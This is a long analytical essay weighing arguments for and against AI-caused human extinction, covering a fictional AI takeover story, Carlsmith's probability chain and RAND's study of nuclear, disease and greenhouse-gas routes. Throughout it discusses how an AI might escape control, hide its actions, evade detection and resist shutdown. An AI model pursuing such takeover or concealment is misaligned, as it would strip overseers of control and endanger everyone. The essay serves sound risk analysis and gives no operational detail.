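The middle of the book follows an invented AI called Sable that escapes its makers and takes over the world. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the scenario "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that added detail makes a story less likely (overlooking this is the conjunction fallacy), and that any particular path becomes very improbable after a few choices. They wrote the story because stories can be compelling in ways that dry argument can't. Where feasible, they gave several options at the same point to show that the story goes badly whichever one happens.

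The story therefore serves as an example. If it is coherent, there is at least one conceivable route to extinction, and a reader who finds a flaw in it has ruled out only that route. But Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the options in the story. Letting a sceptic decide what goes wrong for Sable and how people respond, as the players could in the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, would be a harder test.

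In the terms Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Resources for Introduction*, the route is a hard call and the ending is an easy one. They give two reasons why an ending can be easier to predict than the route to it. The first is that many paths lead to the same place. Nobody can follow the molecules of an ice cube in hot tea, but it will melt, because nearly all the arrangements those molecules could reach are melted ones. The second is that something is steering towards the ending. A physicist can support the ice cube prediction by counting arrangements, but nobody can count the futures that contain a superintelligence, so the argument relies mostly on steering, which the book usually illustrates with chess.

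### Losing to Stockfish

Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win. The book's website uses this comparison in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* to argue that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

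In chess this inference is sound, and we can even say how sound. The Elo system rates players by their past results. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the human record at 2882. With a gap of 818 points, the expected score E is about 0.009, so the highest-rated human in history could expect less than one point from a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

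That confidence depends on several features of chess. The rules are fixed and both players know them. Checkmate settles who has won. Anyone can use the records of a huge number of games to work out how much a given difference in strength matters. And we know Stockfish's aim, because programmers built it to win.

The laws of physics are at least as fixed as the rules of chess, but nobody knows all their consequences. Yudkowsky thinks this puts us in a worse position than a chess player facing a stronger opponent. If someone sent the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, a craftsman might build it but would still be astonished by the cold air, because he wouldn't know the law of nature it uses. A smarter AI may similarly defeat us in ways we didn't know were possible.

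On the other hand, some consequences are impossible to predict, no matter how intelligent the predictor. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather, where small uncertainties grow so fast that after about ten days a simulation does worse than the historical averages for the place. This is a strong reason to doubt that a takeover plan with twenty steps worked out in advance would succeed, but a weaker reason to doubt an opponent that keeps watching and adjusting, as a sailor can cross an ocean without a month's forecast.

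The world also has no agreed equivalent of checkmate. The book's conclusion requires the AI to win permanently and completely, while people only have to prevent that, even if through a stalemate or a bad compromise. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate a rating gap for the formula.

The difference in aims matters most. Chess is evidence, at most, that a superintelligence would get what it was steering towards. Whether that would involve our deaths depends on the premises about goals, and chess provides no evidence about those.

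### A queen down

Chess players also start with equal forces, but Understanding AI's book review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power.

Handicaps matter in chess. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. AlphaZero, a chess program rated around 3500, would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. This calculation assumes that losing pieces weakens a strong program as much as it weakens any other player. The engine Komodo overcame a smaller handicap in actual play in November 2020, when it started two pawns down and beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. A large enough advantage in skill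 can make up for some missing material. The disagreement is about how much material an AI in a data centre would be missing, and whether it could acquire more before anyone noticed.

Understanding AI also objects that a person can easily avoid humiliation by a chess engine. Someone who runs a copy of the same engine and plays the moves it recommends has about an even chance. Windows on Theory similarly argues that humans in a conflict with AI would use every tool they had, including other AIs.

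An advising AI only helps if it is on our side, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't be, because its makers would have trained it by the same methods. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other. Understanding AI, however, predicts that developers will still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. The objection about power therefore depends on whether developers can control what an AI is trying to do.

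### "How exactly?"

Many people who hear the argument ask how exactly the AI would kill everyone. Supporters of the argument often reply that the method doesn't matter, just as a chess champion would beat you whatever opening he played. If someone then suggests a method, such as tiny self-copying machines, and a critic finds fault with it, supporters say the critic has missed the point, and the exchange can repeat for a long time.

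The fact that nobody can name a route to human extinction is a weak reason to think none exists, since people have lost wars to weapons they had never heard of. Asking for routes is still useful, because if every proposed route runs into the same obstacle, that obstacle may block the unknown routes too. For instance, almost any plan to kill everyone would need physical equipment, and an AI that no longer had people to maintain its power stations would have to maintain them itself.

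The need for experiments may be another common obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Understanding AI argues that this is hard to reconcile with the book's opening chapters, which say that nobody, however clever, can predict the results of evolution or of AI training. Living things come from the same kind of process, so a designer of organisms would have to run experiments, which take time and go wrong. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than we do, but the number matters because a plan that takes years of laboratory work gives people years to notice it. A few months before the book came out, researchers at RAND had examined three physical routes to extinction.

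The question also matters for preparation, because someone who knows only the ending can do little except try to prevent the AI from being built.

### Intelligence and power

The claim that a superintelligence would win often rests on another comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and now decide whether chimpanzees survive, so something more intelligent than us would decide whether we survive.

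David Chapman, who worries more about AI systems already in use, replies in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people real power only began to accumulate a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than growth in innate intelligence. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from better brains either. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a similar point about the growth of human understanding, and adds that we are not as helpless as chimpanzees because we can describe any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. This offers limited comfort, since programmers can describe Stockfish in computational terms and still lose to it.

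In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) takes the danger seriously but calls the chimpanzee argument "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated human would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The cultural explanation is less informative about AI than about early humans, though. Our ancestors had to build their culture from nothing. A language model trains on a large part of what people have written, and copies of an AI can share what they learn far faster than people can. But an AI doesn't inherit the physical side of civilisation, such as the mines, factories and laboratories, and the people who run them.

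Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn this into a general account in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They distinguish *capability*, what an AI system is able to do, from *power*, the ability to change its environment. The route to disaster then has two links: growing capability leads to growing power, and growing power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. People can still intervene at either link. Someone like Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so everything depends on whether it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think the opposite. They put little trust in alignment, and would rather limit what an AI can reach and do, by giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing cut-outs that stop it automatically. (Their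 wider policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures.)

They also think that AI will rarely leave people far behind, because the fair comparison is with people who use AI themselves. Chess is an exception because it rewards raw speed. In most areas that matter, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. They therefore make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

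The persuasion claim is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. A convincing test would require persuading subjects to do something that seriously harmed them, which no ethics committee would allow. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which governments may deliberately give power so that it can overwhelm an enemy.

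### The AI Futures reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers the claim that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. It cites a 2017 paper that jokingly used the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible definition. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

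The AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason to think today's best humans have reached that limit. In 1980, someone looking for the best possible forecasters would have chosen professional pundits. Since then, researchers have found more accurate "superforecasters", and improved their results further by putting them into teams and giving them better tools. The Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it may be closer to its ceiling than, say, energy generation.

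This answers the argument about a human ceiling well, but it doesn't show that capability turns into power. For that, the group relies on the claim that people will hand power over. They point out that the most reckless users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt approved software for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. The group also expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt powerful systems early. Access matters most in those places, and limiting an AI's access works only if the people in charge want to limit it.

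The group thinks that monitoring and restricted access will work as controls early on, while AI is near the human level. They compare using these measures against a much smarter AI to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A spy agency protects its computers, but it also has to worry about whether its staff are loyal.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could show this. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, citing the forecasting site Metaculus, where the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. They also recall that in early March 2020 some people thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to plan for, because it required unproven assumptions. This comparison is limited, because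 pandemics had happened before and epidemiologists could watch this one spread.

The deepest disagreement is about whether AI will soon begin rapidly improving itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen within two to ten years of writing. If it does, we can infer little about later systems from the limits on today's. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards have much longer to work.

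### Multiplying out the premises

An argument with a definite conclusion is easier to assess if someone assigns probabilities to its steps. Carlsmith did this in April 2021, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

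| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Making safe ones is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
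| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. The 40 per cent he assigned to the step where humanity loses power reflects the chance that people fight back successfully. He thinks there might be a series of worsening failures, in which AIs steal money or seize infrastructure, and that each one could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements before the next. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he doesn't assume that developers get only one try.

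In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to the estimates can double the result. If the four middle probabilities each go up by ten percentage points, the product rises from 5.1 to 10.4 per cent.

That sensitivity is one reason to distrust the method. Its estimates may also be too low, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 per cent, so each extra stage tends to reduce the overall probability by more than it should.

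It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. His win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that the doubts about him were mistaken, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. Yudkowsky calls the failure to raise the later odds in this way the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith raises the same worry about his own numbers. In a world where AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, today's safeguards have failed badly, and someone living there might think the next step much more than 40 per cent likely.

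As Carlsmith says, the product also covers only disasters that pass through all six stages, so his 5 per cent isn't an estimate of all the danger from AI. It leaves out, for example, a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to start a pandemic.

None of this proves that the true figure is high. A chain can also leave out a stage at which things might have gone right, which makes the product too large.

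### What has to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask the question from the other side. Suppose humanity is still here in a few thousand years. What happened? The three philosophers find four main answers:

- Scientific barriers stopped AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
- Humanity banned the research that would have made it so.
- AI became that powerful, but its goals didn't lead it to destroy us.
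- AI became that powerful and some systems had dangerous goals, but people reliably detected and disabled them.

They think each answer has serious problems. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, and even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs running the economy and its weapons could be dangerous. A ban would need every country to give up something it badly wants. AIs would compete with us for resources and might resent, or at least resist, our attempts to control them. Detection would have to be almost perfect for a very long time. With a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year, humanity would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years.

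Cappelen and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Their model has four slices, each a safeguard against doom. The probability of doom is the chance that the first safeguard fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 per cent chance of working gets 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the probability of doom is 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent each, it is one in 10,000. They also consider someone who gives each safeguard between 5 and 25 per cent, and report a range of 24 to 81 per cent for doom, though the lower figure should be about 32 per cent (0.75^4).

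Mathematically this is the same procedure as Carlsmith's, since denying any of his premises gives a survival story, but here the reader has to explain how humanity survives rather than how it is destroyed. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists, who can easily call a story of destruction speculative, to notice that their own expectations are a kind of story too. The same warning about multiplying probabilities applies, because the chance of detection depends on whether alignment has failed. If it has, the AIs will be trying to escape detection, so someone who gave detection a 50 per cent chance might lower it to 20 per cent. This raises the moderate optimist's probability of destruction from about 6 to 10 per cent.

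The list also has no obvious place for Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, in which AI becomes extremely capable but people never give it much power. The closest layer is detecting and disabling bad systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limiting systems' access from the start, which doesn't require detecting bad ones. Adding this as a fifth layer with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve everyone's estimate of the probability of doom.

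The survival stories can imply opposite actions. If our best hope is a ban, a frightening accident might save us by persuading governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest planning how to use an accident, though they don't conclude that people should let one happen. Anyone who expects detection to save us would instead put the effort into preventing accidents.

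### What could count against it

A superintelligence that left everyone alive would refute the book, but building one to test this would kill everyone if the book is right. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and it is on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* The charge of unfalsifiability applies more to the book's final prediction than to its premises.

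On Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI's general helpfulness is not evidence of whether its goals are good or strange. An AI will be helpful in training if developers have given it good goals, but also if it has strange goals that happen to overlap with what they wanted. He looks instead at cases where good and strange goals would lead to different behavior, such as chatbots that encourage users experiencing psychosis even though they can say that they shouldn't. He takes these cases as some evidence for strange goals.

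If so, the absence of such cases must be evidence against strange goals. Suppose someone thinks the two theories equally likely, and expects bizarre failures with 90 per cent probability if the goals are strange and 60 per cent if they are good. Seeing the failures raises the probability of strange goals from 50 to 60 per cent. Not seeing them, after a proper search, would lower it to 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the direction of each change would be the same for any numbers that made the failures more likely under strange goals. If increasingly capable models show fewer and fewer such failures, Soares should become less worried, even if only slightly.

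He could answer that a clever enough AI would hide its failures. MIRI warns that training against dangerous thoughts may teach an AI to conceal them. Good behaviour would then become less informative as AIs improve. The most useful evidence therefore comes from systems that are still bad at deception, or from tools that let researchers read an AI's goals without relying on its behaviour. For example, researchers could plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a separate team can find it. Repeated success as models grew would count against the premise that developers can't know or choose an AI's goals.

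The other premises can also be tested. MIRI holds that the ability to finish long projects comes with stubbornness about goals. If AIs could do months of difficult work and still accepted correction or shutdown halfway through, without any sign that they were pretending, that would seriously weaken the argument. If AI's abilities stalled for a long time despite much more computing power, that would count against the claim that there is no ceiling near the human level.

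Testing the claim that a superintelligence would win requires evidence like the record of handicap games in chess. Testers could pit AIs against less skilled defenders with more resources, on networks or in simulated laboratories, and measure how much extra skill it takes to overcome a given disadvantage. If modest restrictions on access repeatedly outweighed large gains in skill, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would look stronger. Extending the results to a superintelligence would still be a leap, as it is with results from Stockfish.

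## RAND's test of three routes to human extinction

In May 2025, four months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. RAND is an American research organisation that became famous for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human being by any of three routes that people can already describe: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

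Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the RAND researchers asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if enough people survived to keep the species going.

### The hypothesis

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe out. They then tried to refute the hypothesis, which would take only one convincing scenario.

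The hypothesis is hard to refute as worded. Because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that might or might not kill everyone does not refute it. The hypothesis also covers only scenarios that somebody can describe, so it would still be true if the only route to extinction were one that no human can think of. It could therefore pass the test without telling us much about whether we are safe, whereas refuting it would be important.

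### Counting the survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disaster would have to kill all but roughly one in two million to cause extinction.

Nuclear weapons probably can't cause human extinction, and RAND's team found "no plausible way" for AI to use them to do so. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, about one for every 670,000 people, and people are too spread out for each warhead to kill that many. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI chose the targets with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, though a smaller amount could still ruin harvests for years.

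The team did find ways AI might help start a nuclear war, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises them. A government might give AI models a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions with propaganda or false technical data, or gain unauthorised control through computer networks. The team's verdict is about how many people such a war would kill, so it gives little reassurance that AI couldn't cause one.

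For disease, the calculation depends on how many people it reaches as well as how many of those it kills. If a disease reaches a fraction r of N people and kills a fraction k of the people it reaches, the number of survivors is

S = N(1 − rk).

A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 820,000 people alive, whether they had survived infection or avoided it. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. They thought the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they knew what was happening. An AI would have to find and kill those people too, while the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running were also dying. The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, and couldn't rule them out.

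Ordinary climate change fails the test, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can mass-produce greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

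Summaries of the study often omit this last result. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (September 2026) reports that the team accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. That is roughly right for nuclear war, but for the gases, the team found a physical route to extinction and was unsure only whether AI would have much to do with it.

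### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

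Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The objective needn't come from the AI. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a perfectly obedient but extremely powerful AI could do enormous damage in the hands of such a group. Ensuring that an AI has no murderous goals of its own would not remove this danger.

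It is also doubtful that every route requires an AI to survive without people. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for the greenhouse-gas route includes only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. That makes sense, because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running. Vermeer includes the survival requirement because somebody would have to kill the remaining people after society collapsed, which applies well to a pandemic but less well to a planet that is becoming uninhabitable.

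### Barriers and warning signs

Unlike an endpoint argument, the RAND team's results show which barriers currently protect us, and therefore which changes ought to worry us.

| Route | Main barrier | Finding | Possible warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone | No plausible way to cause extinction | Nuclear stockpiles grow many times larger |
| Disease | Isolated communities, and AI's dependence on people | Undecided | Power stations and data centres start to run without staff |
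| Powerful greenhouse gases | The scale of production, and the difficulty of hiding it | Extinction is possible, but AI's part is unclear | Unexplained amounts of these gases appear in the air |

Some of the barriers are likely to last longer than others. Companies have commercial reasons to automate maintenance, so AI's dependence on human workers could weaken even if nobody intended any harm. The difficulty of hiding a vast release of greenhouse gas is likely to last longer, because nobody makes money from hiding one.

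Dispersal protects people only against a danger that has to reach them one place at a time. It works against bombs, and fairly well against disease if people have enough warning, but it is useless against a change to the whole atmosphere. This distinction also helps in judging routes the RAND team did not consider. A new weapon that has to reach people one place at a time would face much the same obstacle as bombs and disease, but a new way of altering something everyone depends on might not.

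Some of the warning signs concern AI itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list also includes hiding and gaining access to such systems. But an AI could escape human control without being able to survive without people, so loss of control could happen even if RAND's conditions for extinction were not met.

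Moon has since worked on other kinds of warning signs. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

Based on these barriers, Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless. He supports research on AI safety as well, because the same precautions help against smaller, more certain harms.

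He opposes halting AI development because he thinks a halt makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits. The RAND study doesn't support so strong a claim. Someone could care a great deal about the benefits and still accept a delay if the danger were large enough. Deciding whether it is requires weighing the danger against the benefits, and the RAND team deliberately avoided estimating probabilities.

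### Extinction as the threshold

Vermeer's team studied only extinction because they wanted to take the most extreme claims seriously. As a result, a war that killed four billion people would count as a failed route to extinction.

In a late 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental apocalypse argue that human extinction is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is safe. They point out that RAND dismissed the nuclear route because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, even though a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. They would rather focus on how people might misuse AI, since software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

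The objection is fair when people use the study to judge how dangerous AI is, but less fair as a criticism of the team, which set out to answer a narrower question. RAND has also studied disasters short of extinction. RAND (2024), a report intended to help America's disaster agency, FEMA, assessed AI as a global catastrophic risk alongside asteroid impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott said that one danger keeping him up at night was the return of smallpox, if AI gave bad actors technical knowledge that used to be rare. His colleague Benjamin Boudreaux was more concerned about harms that build up slowly and weaken institutions, and that don't require superintelligence.

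The number of survivors alone does not sharply separate a catastrophe from extinction. According to the report, the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first catastrophe, because a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Others object that the threshold makes extinction look harder than it is. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, replied to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, because they need only enough force to make the rest give up. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That was about 0.013 per cent of its population, equivalent to about a million people worldwide today. The Observatory argues that once an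 AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked.

Rotterdam is a weak basis for that calculation. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and had been fighting there for days. Other countries kept fighting after far heavier losses. The world also has no single government that could surrender for everyone.

The point about the order of events is stronger. RAND's barriers depend on people being free to resist. Communities can isolate themselves, inspectors can measure the air, and workers can refuse to help. An AI that already governed the world wouldn't need to hide its factories from inspectors, because the inspectors would work for it. In that case, the study shows that extinction probably requires an earlier loss of control. The important question is then how hard it would be for an AI to take control, which RAND's physical limits don't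 answer.

### More than three routes

The Existential Risk Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that human researchers happened to examine. This is a common answer to people who ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, and it has some historical support. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen doesn't think Leahy was foolish, since anyone who didn't know a great deal of new physics could reasonably doubt that two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. A study of the deadliest weapons done in 1900, even one as careful as RAND's, would have left out the atomic bomb.

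A reader who commented on the Observatory's reply wanted at least one strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory offered only general ways for an AI to gain control, such as manipulating people's beliefs or hiring them with stolen money. Other routes may still exist, but the objection doesn't include a specific one that researchers could test in a second study.

Routes can also combine. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute complain in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* that most studies look at one catastrophe at a time, so nobody has a good understanding of how they interact. RAND's team acknowledged that a capable enemy might use several methods together, and that a disease wouldn't have to be so lethal if another form of attack followed it.

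How much a combination of disasters matters depends on who survives each one. Suppose two disasters each kill 99.99 per cent of people. If survival in one is unrelated to survival in the other, about 82 people live through both. If the same people are safe each time, because they live on remote islands with their own food, 820,000 survive. Two routes that each fall far short of extinction could therefore cause it together, or could add almost nothing to each other. To find out, researchers would need to study which communities are protected against which dangers, because studying each route separately wouldn't show whether the same communities survive both.

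Breakthrough Journal raises a different problem with treating the routes separately. RAND's team considered whether an AI could secretly use industry on a huge scale to make greenhouse gases, but they treated the number of warheads as fixed. If an AI could secretly take over that much industry, it isn't clear why it couldn't also make more warheads.

One possible reason for treating them differently is that governments guard and count the materials for nuclear weapons, whereas the gases are products of ordinary chemical industry. The team would still have to show that this difference is large enough, because both verdicts depend on it. If an AI could hide any amount of industry, the limit of 12,000 warheads would no longer protect anyone. If it couldn't hide a chemical programme of that size, it couldn't use the only clear physical route to extinction either.

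Vermeer said in September 2026 that forecasts of extinction from AI are better understood as "prophecies", because they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions", the Los Angeles Times reported. Scientists can calculate how much gas it would take to overheat the planet, but whether an AI could conceal producing it is much closer to the untestable assumptions he criticized.

### From the first failure to the last survivor

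RAND's team worked on the end of the story, where an AI already has weapons or factories and the question is who survives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, begins much earlier. They ask what goes wrong first, how the harm spreads, why the safeguards fail and why people can't recover. For a disaster that ends in an existential catastrophe, they give roughly this sequence:

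1. An AI system, or the way people use it, becomes dangerous.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve what is left, or to recover, also fail.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step requires its own evidence. An AI's escape from a test, for example, provides evidence about the first step or two but little about the sixth. Chin had also traced causal steps from a hazard to a harm, but Sienicki and Sienicki also consider recovery from the harm.

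In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, RAND's nuclear route fails only at the sixth step, so everything up to a catastrophe for civilisation could still happen. Besides extinction, they count as existential a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In that last case, people might live comfortably for thousands of years, so counting survivors would not reveal the loss.

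The start of the sequence is broader too. It might be an AI with the wrong goals, a person using a system that works exactly as intended, an organisation that deploys one carelessly, or competition that makes everyone cut corners. A catastrophe can therefore happen without anyone wanting it. This is compatible with RAND's finding that extinction isn't plausible unless somebody seeks it, because that finding covers only extinction by three physical routes. An accident could more easily cause a collapse than kill the last few thousand people, who live far apart and will try to stay alive.

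Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Here C_AI stands for the abilities of AI systems that could have serious consequences at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to prevent harm. If AI improves faster than control does, the gap grows. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Control may still be adequate by a comfortable margin while the gap grows, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

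Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis covers far more than RAND's but makes far fewer claims that could turn out to be false. It gives no probability of extinction, and a list of steps can't show how likely any of them is. RAND's claim about warheads is narrower, but anyone who knows the size of the world's arsenals can start to check it. Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches in quantified risk models of cyberattacks, which set out a full chain of steps with a number for each.

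### Routes too dangerous to publish

Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed route to extinction before they take the possibility seriously, but a route detailed enough to convince them might also help someone carry out an attack. Anyone who wants to show that a disaster is possible faces this problem, including RAND's team. Sienicki and Sienicki respond to it by leaving out anything an attacker could use.

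Nielsen calls this one of three "persuasion paradoxes". Another is that a route people can already describe in detail doesn't take a superhuman mind to find, so it can't show what a superintelligence would add to the danger. The third is that an argument strong enough to convince people will probably lead them to prevent the disaster, after which the warning may look mistaken.

He is particularly worried about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today, but thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Publishing such a recipe as a warning would itself be a disaster.

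Nielsen accepts that people are right to want more than an intuition. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials might work and how a runaway reaction would follow. But they sent their warning to him rather than to a newspaper, and he could have it checked in secret.

A scientist can safely publish a demonstration that a route to extinction doesn't work, but has good reason to keep quiet about one that does, so the public record is likely to look more reassuring than the full evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some specialist knows a workable route, and a 20 per cent chance that a specialist who knew one would publish it. Finding nothing in print should lower the first estimate only to about 44 per cent.

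However, people should not give secret evidence the same weight as evidence they have seen. Anyone can claim to know a route to extinction that is too dangerous to reveal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true. One compromise is to show the details to reviewers with security clearance, who then publish which barrier failed without explaining how to get past it. RAND's finding on greenhouse gases is public in roughly this form. Readers can learn that the gases exist, how long they last and roughly how much would be too much, which is enough for a government to decide to watch for them. For biological weapons, even that much detail might help an attacker too much, and the public would have to rely largely on the reviewers' word.

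## Recommender systems and slow social damage

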